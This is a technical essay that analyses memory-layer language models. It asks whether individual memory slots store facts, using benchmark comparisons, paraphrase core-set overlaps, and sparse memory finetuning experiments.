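Better evidence that memory layers help especially with facts comes from a smaller experiment, apparently on the model with 373 million base parameters. The team scored versions of it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. When six feed-forward layers were replaced with memory layers instead of one, the model's general score stayed at 2.11, but its score improved from 8.34 to 7.73 on TriviaQA answers and from 12.13 to 11.79 on NaturalQuestions answers. Since the general score didn't change, the model presumably got worse at something else. Memory layers therefore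 seem relatively good at facts, but the experiment compared whole layers, so it doesn't show whether each fact is stored in one slot or spread over three hundred.

### Would any extra parameters have done the same?

PEER offers the most useful comparison. He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, uses product keys to look up tiny functions instead of fixed vectors. Each entry has a key and two further vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and contributes

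$$g_i(x)\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight from the lookup and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. In effect, each entry is a single feed-forward neuron that the model fetches when it needs it.

Each PEER entry takes two vectors, so Berges and colleagues gave their PEER models 768 × 768 entries, 44% fewer than the slots in the Memory models, to keep the total size similar. With 8–11% more parameters in total, PEER scored higher than Memory on NaturalQuestions at all four model sizes and on TriviaQA at three of the four. At the largest size it nearly matched Memory+ on TriviaQA (42.46 compared with 42.89). PEER would have done worse than Memory if recall depended on how many separate records a model can look up, so the number of sparsely used parameters predicts factual recall better than the number of entries does. PEER's entries could still hold one fact each, so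 the comparison doesn't rule out fact slots, but it shows that the benchmark gains are no evidence for them in particular.

A mixture-of-experts model is even less like a lookup table. It has several complete feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to one or a few of them. In Meta's results it barely gained on NaturalQuestions and lost ground on TriviaQA, but this is only weak evidence that lookup tables have a special advantage with facts, because the baseline was weak. At the largest size it had only four experts. During training each expert selected its own tokens, but in the evaluation each token went to a single expert, so the model was tested under a different routing rule from the one used in training.

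Mixtures of experts have done much better at facts in other studies. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained mixtures with 8 to 64 experts, and one with 256, sending each token to two experts. On a set of factual benchmarks that included TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, scores followed the total number of parameters, almost regardless of how many the model used for each token. The training data included the benchmarks' training questions, so all the models' absolute scores may be inflated. In a cleaner test, models memorised a made-up phone book. The largest book that a model could recall with over 90% accuracy also depended on its total parameters, and a mixture that used 42 million parameters per token beat a dense model with ten times that many.

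Each expert in these mixture-of-experts models has hundreds of neurons and no numbered slots, yet the models improve at factual recall much as models with memory layers do. These gains therefore don't require slot-like storage. Berges and colleagues claim "only high level empirical evidence" on factuality.

### Better recall from the same slots

In several of Meta's comparisons, recall improved without any added slots, though it should depend mainly on the number of slots if each fact had its own. Adding a million slots to the dense model raised its NaturalQuestions score by 2.1 points, and switching from Memory to Memory+, with the same million slots, raised it by another 3.9. On TriviaQA, adding the slots raised the score more than switching to Memory+ did (6.8 points versus 3.4).

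Most of that improvement seems to come from reading the pool at several depths. These are the results for different placements in a 24-layer model, sorted by the TriviaQA figure (lower is better):

| Memory layers at | TriviaQA answers | NaturalQuestions answers | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 12, 20 | 7.20 | 11.32 | 2.06 |
| 12, 16, 20 | 7.54 | 11.60 | 2.08 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 7.64 | 11.79 | 2.07 |
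| 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 21 | 7.73 | 11.79 | 2.11 |
| 12 | 8.34 | 12.13 | 2.11 |

Going from one memory layer to the best three lowers the negative log-likelihood on TriviaQA by 1.14. If the logarithms are natural, this makes the correct answer about three times as likely. The extra reads alone probably don't explain the improvement, because the team found that reading more than 128 slots per token in a layer helps little.

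*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) suggests why depth might matter. An ordinary language model uses several layers to recall one fact, often with gaps between them, and it can reach the same fact by more than one route. A model with three memory layers could use an early lookup to identify the person a text is about and a later one to retrieve that person's birthplace. The two lookups could use entirely different slots, and then no single slot would hold the whole fact.

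An early lookup may be useful only in combination with later ones. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), which attaches a different kind of memory to a frozen model, found that the memory worked less well in early layers than in deeper layers or spread evenly across the model. That agrees with what Lample and colleagues found in 2019. Yet Meta's best arrangement includes layer 4, and it beats the one that uses layer 16 in its place.

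When layers at different depths share a pool, training may divide it so that some slots serve layer 4 and others serve layer 20. Or the same slots may serve all three layers, which would require their values to be useful at very different stages of processing. Counting the slots that more than one layer uses would help distinguish these possibilities, but Berges and colleagues do not report this overlap.

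The three layers also have more keys and query networks than one layer, so part of the gain may come from finding the right slots more reliably. Longer keys had some effect of this kind in a single memory layer, where going from 256 to 2,048 numbers per key improved the TriviaQA figure from 8.34 to 7.83, nearly half the improvement from the best three-layer setup. Results for key lengths in between were erratic, though, and on NaturalQuestions the figure rose from 12.13 to 12.37 before falling to 11.98. Differences of about 0.2 in these experiments probably don't mean much.

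### Sixteen million small values

In another experiment, the team kept the total size of the values constant, so making the values longer meant having fewer of them. The model's hidden vector has 1,024 numbers, and an extra matrix converts values of other lengths to that size.

| Slots | Numbers per value | General text | NaturalQuestions answers | TriviaQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16M | 64 | 2.15 | 12.86 | 8.75 |
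| 4M | 256 | 2.14 | 12.63 | 8.49 |
| 1M | 1,024 | 2.11 | 12.13 | 8.34 |
| 512k | 2,048 | 2.14 | 12.49 | 8.53 |

Sixteen million short values did worse than a million long ones on all three measures. At first sight, this seems to count against the idea that each slot holds one fact. If each slot did, the short values should have done better, because they provide sixteen times as many places for facts. Each short value also has enough room, since picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits and its 64 numbers can hold far more than that.

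But shortening the values changes two other things. The conversion matrix turns 64 numbers into 1,024, so everything the layer can add to the hidden vector lies within 64 dimensions. Even if every slot held one token, it would be hard to raise that token's score without also raising many others, because 32,000 tokens would have to share those 64 dimensions. The layer also reads the same number of slots as before, so it gets 8,192 numbers per token instead of 131,072. Either change could explain the worse results even if every slot held a fact.

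The bottom row is easier to interpret because values longer than the hidden vector can't add new directions. Halving the number of slots to make the values longer therefore brings no benefit, and the scores get slightly worse. More full-length slots do help, as the larger Memory+ models show. The experiment makes it unlikely that a slot needs only enough room to identify an answer, but even that conclusion depends on how much harm the 64-dimensional bottleneck does.

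### Why a value no longer has a fixed meaning in the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection relies on a value always pushing the hidden vector in the same direction, with only the strength varying. In Memory+ this isn't true. After the lookup, the layer multiplies the weighted sum of values by a gate that depends on the input, and then by a matrix. Writing $*$ for multiplication number by number, the output is

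$$\Big(\sum_i s_i v_i * g(x)\Big)W_2,\qquad g(x)=\mathrm{silu}(xW_1)$$

where $s_i$ is the total weight that the layer's heads give slot $i$. The function $\mathrm{silu}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, with a minimum of about −0.28. Both multiplications distribute over the sum, so slot $i$ contributes

$$c_i(x)=s_i\,\big(v_i * g(x)\big)W_2$$

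The direct effect on the score of token $w$, whose row in the output matrix is $e_w$, is then

$$e_w\cdot c_i(x)=s_i\sum_j v_{ij}\,g_j(x)\,a_{wj},\qquad a_w=W_2e_w$$

The gate lets the input change which tokens the slot favours, because the input changes each $g_j(x)$ separately. Without the gate, the input could change only $s_i$, which scales the effect on every token equally.

In a two-dimensional example, a slot has the value $v=(1,1)$ and is read with a weight of 1. The vector $a$ is $(1,-1)$ for the token "hot" and $(-1,1)$ for "cold".

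| | $xW_1$ | Gate $g(x)$ | Effect on "hot" | Effect on "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (2, −2) | (1.76, −0.24) | +2 | −2 |
| Text B | (−2, 2) | (−0.24, 1.76) | −2 | +2 |
| No gate | – | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The same value favours "hot" in one text and "cold" in the other. Projecting it without the gate, even with $W_2$ included, gives zero for both tokens, so an analyst would conclude that the slot is unrelated to temperature.

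Averaging over the inputs that read the slot is a partial remedy. Weighting each input by how strongly it reads the slot gives a mean gate

$$\bar g_i=\frac{\sum_x s_i(x)\,g(x)}{\sum_x s_i(x)}$$

and $(v_i*\bar g_i)W_2$ is then exactly the slot's average contribution per unit of weight. If 90% of the weight comes from texts like A, the averages are +1.6 for "hot" and −1.6 for "cold", a fair description of most reads. If A and B contribute equally, the averages are zero, although every single read moves both scores by 2. An average therefore needs a measure of spread beside it, such as the share of reads that push in roughly the same direction as the average. It also needs to be worked out separately for each of the three layers, since the same slot meets different inputs at each depth. And it covers only the direct effect on the output, leaving out whatever later layers do with the contribution.

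The gate also weakens the evidence from records of slot reads, because a slot can rank first in the lookup and still add almost nothing if the gate is near zero wherever the slot's value is large. The length of $c_i(x)$ is therefore a better measure of a slot's influence than its softmax weight. This also applies to later work. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) analyses slots in memory layers that have the same gate.

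Many ordinary feed-forward layers also have gates, but those gates don't cause this problem. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes the usual gated neuron, which computes two numbers from the input and scales a fixed output vector by their product. The input can change the vector's length or flip its sign, but can't otherwise change its direction. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) likewise treats a neuron's output vector as fixed, with only its scaling dependent on the input.

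The memory layer has the same form if we group its output by coordinate instead of by slot. Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th number of the weighted sum of values. The output is then

$$\sum_j y_j\,g_j(x)\,(W_2)_j$$

where $(W_2)_j$ is the $j$-th row of $W_2$. So the layer amounts to 2,048 gated neurons in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and a slot's value is a list of 2,048 settings for them. The fixed output vectors belong to the neurons. Vocabulary projection could be applied to those rows, and a slot whose value had only a few large numbers might be readable as a short list of neurons. Nothing in the design encourages values of that kind, however.

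The benefit of the gate seems small by comparison. When the team added it to a single memory layer, the general score stayed at 2.11, while TriviaQA improved from 8.34 to 8.09 and NaturalQuestions from 12.13 to 12.05. PEER almost matches Memory+ on TriviaQA with entries whose outputs always point in the direction of $v_i$, so good factual recall doesn't seem to require values whose direction changes with the input.

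## How many slots one fact touches: the paraphrase experiment of 2025

In October 2025, Lin and colleagues examined how many slots a fact uses, which benchmark scores can't show, by recording which slots a model reads when given the same fact in different wordings. Typically, 100 to 500 slots were common to all the wordings. This overlap is far larger than evenly spread random reads would produce, but much of it may come from words the wordings share.

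The experiment used a model with 1.3 billion base parameters and 22 layers. A memory layer with a million slots replaces the feed-forward part of layer 12, and each of its four heads reads 32 slots per token. The researchers wanted to teach the model new facts by retraining only a few slots, so that it would forget less of what it already knew. They studied which slots the model read to see how few might be enough.

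### From paraphrases to a core set

Lin and colleagues turned each question from TriviaQA into a statement and paraphrased it enough times to fill a training batch, so that each training step taught one fact. In a blog post about the work, *continual learning problem* (2025), Jessy Lin explains that the paraphrases are needed because a model trained only on the sentence "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" could learn where Obama was born, or only that "Hawaii" tends to follow "in".

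Let $R(t)$ be the set of slots that the layer reads anywhere in text $t$. For a question $q$ and paraphrases $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the core set is

$$C=R(q)\cap R(p_1)\cap\dots\cap R(p_n)$$

Suppose the layer reads slots 3, 8, 15 and 40 for the question, slots 3, 8, 22 and 40 for one paraphrase, and slots 3, 9, 15 and 40 for another. The core set is then slots 3 and 40. Slot 15 drops out because the layer doesn't read it for the first paraphrase. It could still help the model learn the fact, since training on the second paraphrase changes its value, and the layer also reads that value for the question. The core set can therefore miss slots that could store a new fact.

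In other ways the definition is generous. A slot counts even if the layer reads it at the start of one text and at the end of another, and a slot with 1% of a head's weight counts as much as one with 90%. The size of the core set also depends on how many paraphrases are used, because each added paraphrase can only remove slots.

Lin and colleagues published three worked examples:

| Fact | Slots in core set | Slots needed to answer |
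|---|---|---|
| The swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban lasted 4 years | 477 | 25 |
| The cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna | 169 | 25 |
| Walter Hagen was the first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

The last column gives the smallest number of trainable slots per training step with which the model learned to answer correctly. The team's main comparison tested 25, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 slots. If the examples used the same settings, "25" means that the true minimum is 25 or fewer, and "100" means that it is between 51 and 100.

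The paper reports that each token reads 1,024 slots, calculated as 32 times 4, but that product is 128. The 1,024 may come from the design of Lample and colleagues, in which each head picks its 32 slots from 32 × 32 candidates.

Teaching the model a fact, such as the name of the cat in *Rising Damp*, doesn't change the fact's core set. The team retrained only the values, and the model has only one memory layer, so the keys and everything that produces the queries stay fixed. A false statement would also have a core set. If the training texts and the answer had all called the cat Prague, the layer would still have read some slots in every one of them. A core set shows that a group of texts leads to the same slots, which can happen even if the model has never stored the fact.

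### What chance would give

A text of 20 tokens makes 2,560 reads, and so reaches at most 2,560 different slots. If reads fell evenly and at random over $N$ slots, the expected number shared by $r$ texts that each read $m$ slots would be

$$N\left(\frac{m}{N}\right)^r$$

With a million slots, two texts would share about 6 slots and three would share about 0.02. Each published example involves a question and at least three paraphrases, and for four texts the expected number is about 0.00004. Against this baseline, even a core set of 100 is enormous. (The slip about 1,024 reads matters here, because with that many reads per token two texts would share about 400 slots by chance.)

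However, real slot use is uneven, which raises the baseline. If an unrelated text reads slot $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected overlap of $r$ such texts is $\sum_i p_i^r$. For a given average $p_i$, this sum is smallest when all the $p_i$ are equal. As $r$ grows, slots with a high $p_i$ make up a larger share of the sum. A slot that every text reads always adds one to the overlap.

The figures in the table depend heavily on the kind of unevenness. The middle column uses the 406,000 effective slots in Lample and colleagues' best million-slot memory. The last column assumes that the model reads the same 300 slots once each for every text and spreads its other reads evenly.

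| Texts compared | Even use of a million slots | Even use of 406,000 slots | 300 slots in every text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 305 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.00004 | 0.0006 | 300 |

A smaller effective table hardly changes the conclusion, but a few hundred slots that are read for nearly all text could account for an entire core set. Published usage figures don't rule this out. If each read carried the same weight, the table in the last column would have a KL divergence from uniform use of about 0.6. Both of Lample and colleagues' million-slot tables had higher values, but they used a different model, so the comparison shows only that the scenario is realistic.

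Some always-read slots could come from punctuation or common words such as "was". Others could come from a start marker, since many language models put the same one in front of every text. Nothing comes before the marker, so its hidden vector is always the same, and the memory layer would read the same 128 slots there each time. If a core-set count included that position, it could add as many as 128 slots to any fact's core set, which is most of the 169 for the cat.

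Lin acknowledges in the post that some slots are general-purpose. For example, when a model reads three slots after "Barack Obama was", some may hold something about Obama while others help with grammar. To choose which slots to retrain, the team favoured those the model reads often on a batch but rarely on a background corpus of ordinary text. The definition of the core set, however, does not include this filter.

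One could easily measure a direct baseline by counting the slots common to four texts: a paraphrase each about the swimmer, the cat and the golfer, and a question about a fourth fact. Subtracting that count from the size of a real core set would give a first estimate of how many of its slots come from the subject matter, including the names.

### How much comes from repeated words

The paraphrases also share something more specific than grammar, because they repeat the same names. Lin and colleagues printed three paraphrases for each example, so we can count the words that appear in all three and also in the question with its answer:

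| Fact | Words in all four texts | Number of words | Core set | Slots per shared word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban | Michelle, Smith, de, Bruin, was, for, attempting, to, a, drugs, test, 4 | 12 | 477 | 40 |
| Walter Hagen | Walter, Hagen, British, Open | 4 | 193 | 48 |
| The cat | Rising, Damp, Vienna | 3 | 169 | 56 |

The more words the texts share, the larger the core set. The swimmer's ban has more than twice as many core slots as Hagen's victory. Nothing about the ban itself seems to require that many, but its paraphrases copy far more of the question's wording. For instance, all of them include "attempting to" and "a drugs test".

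This is only suggestive, because three examples can fall into order by luck, and the texts about the ban are also the longest, which would increase the overlap anyway. The team may have used more paraphrases than it printed, and the extra ones might share fewer words. Still, repeated words could easily produce core sets of this size. The layer reads 128 slots per token, so the 169 slots for the cat are as many as it reads for about 1.3 tokens, and the 477 for the ban are as many as it reads for about 3.7. If each shared word led to the same slots in all four texts about a third of the time, no slot would need to respond to the fact.

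One would expect a partial match like this at layer 12. By then, attention has mixed earlier words into each hidden vector, so "Damp" at the start of a sentence and "Damp" at the end produce different queries. These queries are probably still more alike than those of two unrelated words. Product keys can increase the overlap, because a head often reads several slots from the same row.

To see where in the texts these reads occur, Lin and colleagues also shaded each token by how many core-set slots the layer reads when predicting it, then did the same for the 100 slots that their training method would choose. Reads from both sets often clustered at entity boundaries, such as the edges of a person's name. The team takes this as a hint about where the model reads and writes important memories.

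The finding comes from looking at examples, without a count of how often the pattern holds or a comparison with other tokens. In *continual learning problem*, Lin calls the work "some very basic analysis" and suggests more thorough studies like ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in ordinary language models.

Both ways of choosing slots would favour names even if no slot held a fact. Core sets favour whatever the texts repeat, which in the cat example is only the names. The training method favours slots that ordinary text rarely uses, and names like "Smith-de Bruin" are rare in ordinary text. Unsurprisingly, then, the two sets of slots appear in similar places. They can't coincide fully, since 100 trainable slots cover at most 21% of the 477 in the largest example.

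Still, the layer can select several hundred of the same slots for differently worded sentences, so the keys of those slots must respond to something the sentences share. That could be the fact, the people and things named, or the words themselves.

### What it takes to write a fact

Lin and colleagues take the size of the core set as a rough guide to how many slots a fact is distributed across. But the core set can be large even if the fact is stored in one slot, because each head always reads 32 slots. Suppose a single slot held the cat's name, and every text about the cat produced the same query at some point. All 32 slots that the head read for that query would enter the core set, although 31 of them had nothing to do with the cat.

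The number of slots needed to answer looks like a better measure because it comes from an intervention. With at most 25 trainable slots per training step, the model learned the answer in two of the three examples. That puts an upper limit on how many slots the method needs to teach the fact in those two examples, but it doesn't show how many slots the model would use for a fact learned in pretraining.

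Retraining can give a slot a role it didn't have before. If the model reads a slot at the word "Damp" in the question, training can change that slot's value so that later layers produce "Vienna" from the result. Attention in the ten layers above the memory can carry the change from "Damp" to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. The original fact, if the model had it, could be in other slots or in the feed-forward parts of the other 21 layers.

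The result for Walter Hagen may also reflect how the method ranks slots more than how widely the fact is spread. The method chooses which slots to train from the statements alone. Many of the most distinctive reads in those statements probably occur at "Walter Hagen", but the question doesn't contain his name, which appears only when the model answers. The method may therefore have needed up to 100 trainable slots to include enough of those that the question reads at "British Open". The question about the swimmer gives her full name, so it wouldn't have this problem.

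Whether an experiment uses statements or questions could matter in another way. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for the components that ordinary language models need for one fact in one format, such as an open question or a fill-in-the-blank sentence. They trained a mask to select a small set of neurons and attention heads. The set had to be necessary for that fact in that format but not for other facts or formats.

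They found such sets in all four models they tested. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected components reduced accuracy on the target fact and format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. If a memory layer also stored a fact separately for statements and questions, the core set would omit both copies and contain only the slots that both formats use, which could be just the slots for the name.

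But the evidence for this is indirect. The masks covered neurons and attention heads in models without memory layers. Training the masks penalised components that other formats need, so the method tends to avoid any shared store. Elhelo and colleagues also left plain sentence completion, the format closest to Lin's statements, out of this part of the study. In a separate experiment on training checkpoints, they found that facts a model first acquires in a generative format generally become available in other formats too. Lin's model likewise learned from statements and could then answer questions, so the two formats must share at least some route to the answer.

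The number of slots may also depend on the size of the model. Lin's post suggests that small models have to pack several concepts into the same parameters and that larger models with larger memories might need even fewer slots per fact.

### Two missing controls

Lin and colleagues don't report two comparisons that would help separate facts from names. One keeps the names and changes the fact. The other keeps the fact and replaces the names with descriptions. For the cat in *Rising Damp*, the texts might be:

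| Text | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | The cat in *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. |
| Same names, another fact | A fan of *Rising Damp* moved to Vienna. |
| Same fact, no names | In the sitcom with Leonard Rossiter as a landlord, the cat shared its name with Austria's capital. |

If a slot holds the fact, the layer should read it for the third text but not the second. The reverse should be true of slots that respond to the words. For both texts, the layer would also read slots for the sitcom itself, however a text refers to it, and slots that it reads for nearly all text. An unrelated sentence would identify this last kind, because the layer would read them there too.

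The comparison with descriptions needs its own check, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters may not work out which sitcom the description refers to, or may do so only after layer 12. In either case, the memory layer would read different slots even if one slot held the fact. An experimenter should first confirm that the model can name the sitcom from the description and, ideally, that the hidden vector already contains this information when it reaches the memory layer.

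A milder test uses another name for the same thing, such as an acronym. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) ran this test and a version of the first control on neurons in ordinary models. Their prompts kept the name and changed the attribute, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they looked for the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active across the prompts. The attribute comes before the name, so the model has seen both by then.

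They repeated this for 200 well-known entities in seven models. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, where the best neuron for 99% of the entities was in the first six of 28 layers. When the team multiplied the activity of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, a normalised score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed the team's checks for this kind of selective effect. Such neurons affect several facts about one entity, so a slot that behaved the same way would easily enter the core set of every fact about that entity.

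Yona and colleagues found that the same neuron usually ranked first when they misspelled Obama's name, and they found similar stability for variants of "FBI" and for "Paris" in several languages. They conclude that these neurons represent identity rather than spelling. "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" fit this conclusion less well, because they share a top neuron in the published list but are different entities. Both names end in the same word, and the team measured activity at the last token. The neuron passed the checks for Troy but failed them for Helen of Troy, so it may respond to the word "Troy" wherever it appears. Causal effects and stability across spellings were also much less consistent in most of the other models.

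These results make it plausible that the input to a memory layer at layer 12 already encodes which person or thing the text refers to. A slot there could then activate for Walter Hagen, whatever name the text uses for him, without storing any particular fact about him.

Researchers already have the tools for these comparisons. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to a small Qwen model and logged how often each batch read each slot and how many of up to 200 background batches used it. They used these records to choose slots for training and did not report core sets. Their memory started from random numbers and had only a short recovery phase on instruction data, so its slots may hold little factual knowledge. Lin's model would be a better subject because it learned to use its memory during pretraining. Recording the reads takes only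 one pass through the model for each text, so neither control would require further training.

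## Overwriting chosen slots: which are specific and which serve everything

Counting reads shows which slots a text uses, but not what would happen if their contents changed. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of changing them with a method they call sparse memory finetuning. For each batch of new material, they retrain a few hundred slots that the model reads often on that batch and rarely on ordinary text, then check what the model has forgotten.

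### Scoring a slot against a background corpus

The method ranks slots with TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency"), a formula from document search. Search engines use it to find words that are frequent in one document but rare in the whole collection. Let $c(i)$ be the number of times the layer reads slot $i$ in the current batch, $|B|$ the number of background batches and $n_i$ the number of those in which the layer reads slot $i$ at least once. The slot's score is

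$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

The background corpus is 1,000 random batches of DCLM, a large collection of web text. Each training step changes only the values of the $t$ top-scoring slots, but the other slots still contribute to the output.

Suppose the layer makes 100,000 reads in a batch, which is realistic for 64 paraphrases of one fact.

| | Slot A | Slot B |
|---|---|---|
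| Reads in the batch | 200 | 100 |
| Background batches that use the slot | 900 of 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 |
| First factor | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Second factor | ln(1,001/901) ≈ 0.105 | ln(1,001/10) ≈ 4.61 |
| Score | 0.00021 | 0.0046 |

The layer reads slot A twice as often as slot B, but slot B scores about 22 times higher. A slot that appears in all 1,000 background batches scores zero, no matter how often the layer reads it in the new material.

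Which slots count as rare depends on the size of a background batch, because the formula counts a slot once per batch whether it was read once or a thousand times. A batch of 64 sequences of 64 tokens, as in the TriviaQA training, reads slots about half a million times from a table of a million. If those reads were spread evenly, each slot would appear in 39% of the batches. With sequences of 512 tokens, it would appear in 98%, and the formula would treat an average slot as general.

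### Learning a thousand facts

The team taught the model 1,000 TriviaQA facts one after another, retraining 500 slots per step, or about 0.05% of the table. They compared this with full finetuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) on a model of the same base size without a memory. Full finetuning changes every weight. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W+BA$. This trains far fewer parameters, but the correction still affects every token the model processes.

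Forgetting was measured on NaturalQuestions by the drop in F1, which scores the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. F1 fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory finetuning, although all three methods learned the new facts about equally well. These are relative drops from a low starting point. The dense model seems to have started at an F1 of about 0.14, since the gentlest training settings left it there.

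Restricting the changes to the memory layer is not enough to prevent forgetting. When the team trained every slot that the layer read in a batch, the model learned about as much but forgot more. They also tried selecting slots by raw read count alone, which is the first factor of the formula. With 500 slots, the model again learned about as much but forgot more. With 50 slots, the difference grew, and raw counts gave worse results on both the new facts and the held-out tasks.

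The result at 50 slots suggests that the slots read most often in a batch are largely ones the model also reads on other inputs. Lin and colleagues think some of them help with syntax or general world knowledge. It is less clear why learning suffers, but one likely reason is that the model learns the facts one at a time. If ranking by raw counts selects mostly the same 50 slots for every fact, each new fact partly overwrites the one before. Ranking by TF-IDF would spread the facts over different slots.

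The results also depended on the background corpus. Ranking slots against all the TriviaQA questions instead of web text made the model retain slightly less of what it learned and forget significantly more on held-out tasks. Some slots must therefore be used often in other kinds of text but rarely in trivia questions, so a slot is general or specific only relative to a particular corpus. Ranking against NaturalQuestions worked about as well as ranking against web text.

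Even with NaturalQuestions as the background, the method mainly protects slots that many of the dataset's questions share. A slot that the model needs for only one question would have a low background count, so the method could overwrite it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving more weight to any slot that the layer reads for a question worth preserving.

### What follows from the reads alone

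Much of the low forgetting would occur regardless of what the slots encode. Only the selected values change, so the model's predictions for a text stay exactly the same unless the layer reads a changed slot while processing it. In the example, overwriting slot B leaves the predictions unchanged for at least 991 of the 1,000 background batches, whether B holds a fact, a phrase or nothing useful.

The experiment does show that the table has enough of these rarely used slots to be practical. The layer reads some of them for both the training sentences and the matching question, and training can write an answer into them, which would not have been possible if every slot were in constant use.

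It is unclear how much of the table changed over the whole run. With one step per fact and 500 slots per step, the run could have changed up to 500,000 different slots, nearly half the table, or the same few thousand repeatedly. If half the table had changed, a drop of only 11% would suggest that performance on NaturalQuestions depends little on what most slots contain.

NaturalQuestions scores may not depend much on the memory, since adding a million slots raised those of Meta's similar-sized model by only about two points. Sparse updates can't change facts stored in the other layers.

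The evidence that some slots serve everything is also weaker than it looks, because overwriting a slot that the layer reads nearly everywhere does harm even if the slot was useless before. If slot A's value were all zeros, and the layer read it in 900 batches only because each lookup must return 32 slots per head, deleting it would change almost nothing. But training it on the cat in *Rising Damp* would add a push towards "Vienna" in all of those batches and make the model worse. Showing that a widely read slot is generally useful requires deleting it, which Lin and colleagues did not do.

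### Rare does not mean readable

A slot that ordinary text rarely uses, like B, does not necessarily stand for one thing. The score counts how many background batches use a slot, regardless of what those batches are about. Slot B's nine batches could all mention the same sitcom, or they could cover unrelated subjects, such as a Baltic port, a cricket score and a Latin plant name. The second case is quite possible, since a value's four keys may match different kinds of text.

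Successful learning doesn't show whether a slot was specific beforehand either, since retraining can give it a new role. If slot B had served nine unrelated purposes before, losing them would hardly change scores on standard benchmarks. Lin and colleagues don't describe what the high-scoring slots respond to.

### How much of the effect is the optimiser?

The methods in the main comparison differ in their optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as well as in the choice of slots. The team used SGD for sparse updates and AdamW for full finetuning and LoRA, choosing whichever worked best for each method.

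SGD changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a slot that contributes with a small weight barely changes. AdamW divides each change by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so parameters with small gradients can change about as much as those with large ones. AdamW also uses momentum, which continues earlier changes, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. In a standard implementation, both can change a slot even when its current gradient is zero.

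Sparse updates still forgot less than the other two methods when all three used AdamW, and switching the sparse updates to SGD reduced forgetting further. The 11% therefore reflects both the slot selection and the optimiser. An appendix gives results for the other methods with SGD:

| Method, trained with SGD | New facts (F1) | NaturalQuestions (F1) | Loss on GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
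| Either method, gentlest settings | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, best learner | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full finetuning, learning rate 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full finetuning, learning rate 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |

With SGD, LoRA's score on NaturalQuestions falls by about 36% instead of 71%, but LoRA also learns less than sparse updates, which reach an F1 above 0.7 on the new facts. Full finetuning causes heavy forgetting with either optimiser. The optimiser could explain a fair part of the gap between sparse updates and LoRA, but probably not most of the gap between sparse updates and full finetuning. It matters less for the comparison between TF-IDF and raw counts, because both versions retrain selected slots of the same memory, presumably with the same optimiser.

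### Two follow-ups on a small Qwen model

Two 2026 papers by the same four researchers apply the method to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with about half a billion parameters. In both, they added the memory after pretraining and trained it only briefly on instruction data before the experiment.

In the earlier one, Goyal and colleagues replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers and introduced another way to rank slots. It compares a slot's share of the reads in the current batch, $p(i)$, with its share of background use, $b(i)$:

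$$p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{b(i)}$$

The background share $b(i)$ is $n_i+1$ divided by the sum of that quantity over all slots. A tiny constant is also added to both the batch share and the background share. The per-slot scores add up to the KL divergence of the batch's reads from background use.

This seemingly small change from TF-IDF can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example of slots A and B, we now assume that the average slot appears in 393 of the 1,000 background batches.

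| | Slot A | Slot B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.00021 | 0.0046 | B, by 22 times |
| KL, 16,384 slots | 0.0053 | 0.0065 | B, by 1.2 times |
| KL, about a million slots | 0.0136 | 0.0106 | A, by 1.3 times |

A batch about one fact concentrates its reads on a small part of the table, so nearly every frequently read slot gets a far larger share of reads than it does in the background data, even if that slot appears almost everywhere. In a large table, the KL score can therefore rank a general slot highly when TF-IDF would not select it.

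Goyal and colleagues report that TF-IDF preserved more of the model's performance on NaturalQuestions after training on TriviaQA, but KL was more stable after training on SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. They suggest that KL did slightly worse after TriviaQA because it constrains the model to stay close to the background distribution. However, the KL formula has no such constraint and gives high scores to slots that depart from the background. They show the results only as curves and describe the setup inconsistently. In one passage they give the target task as HellaSwag, with 20,000 samples for the recovery phase, and in another as TriviaQA, with 10,000.

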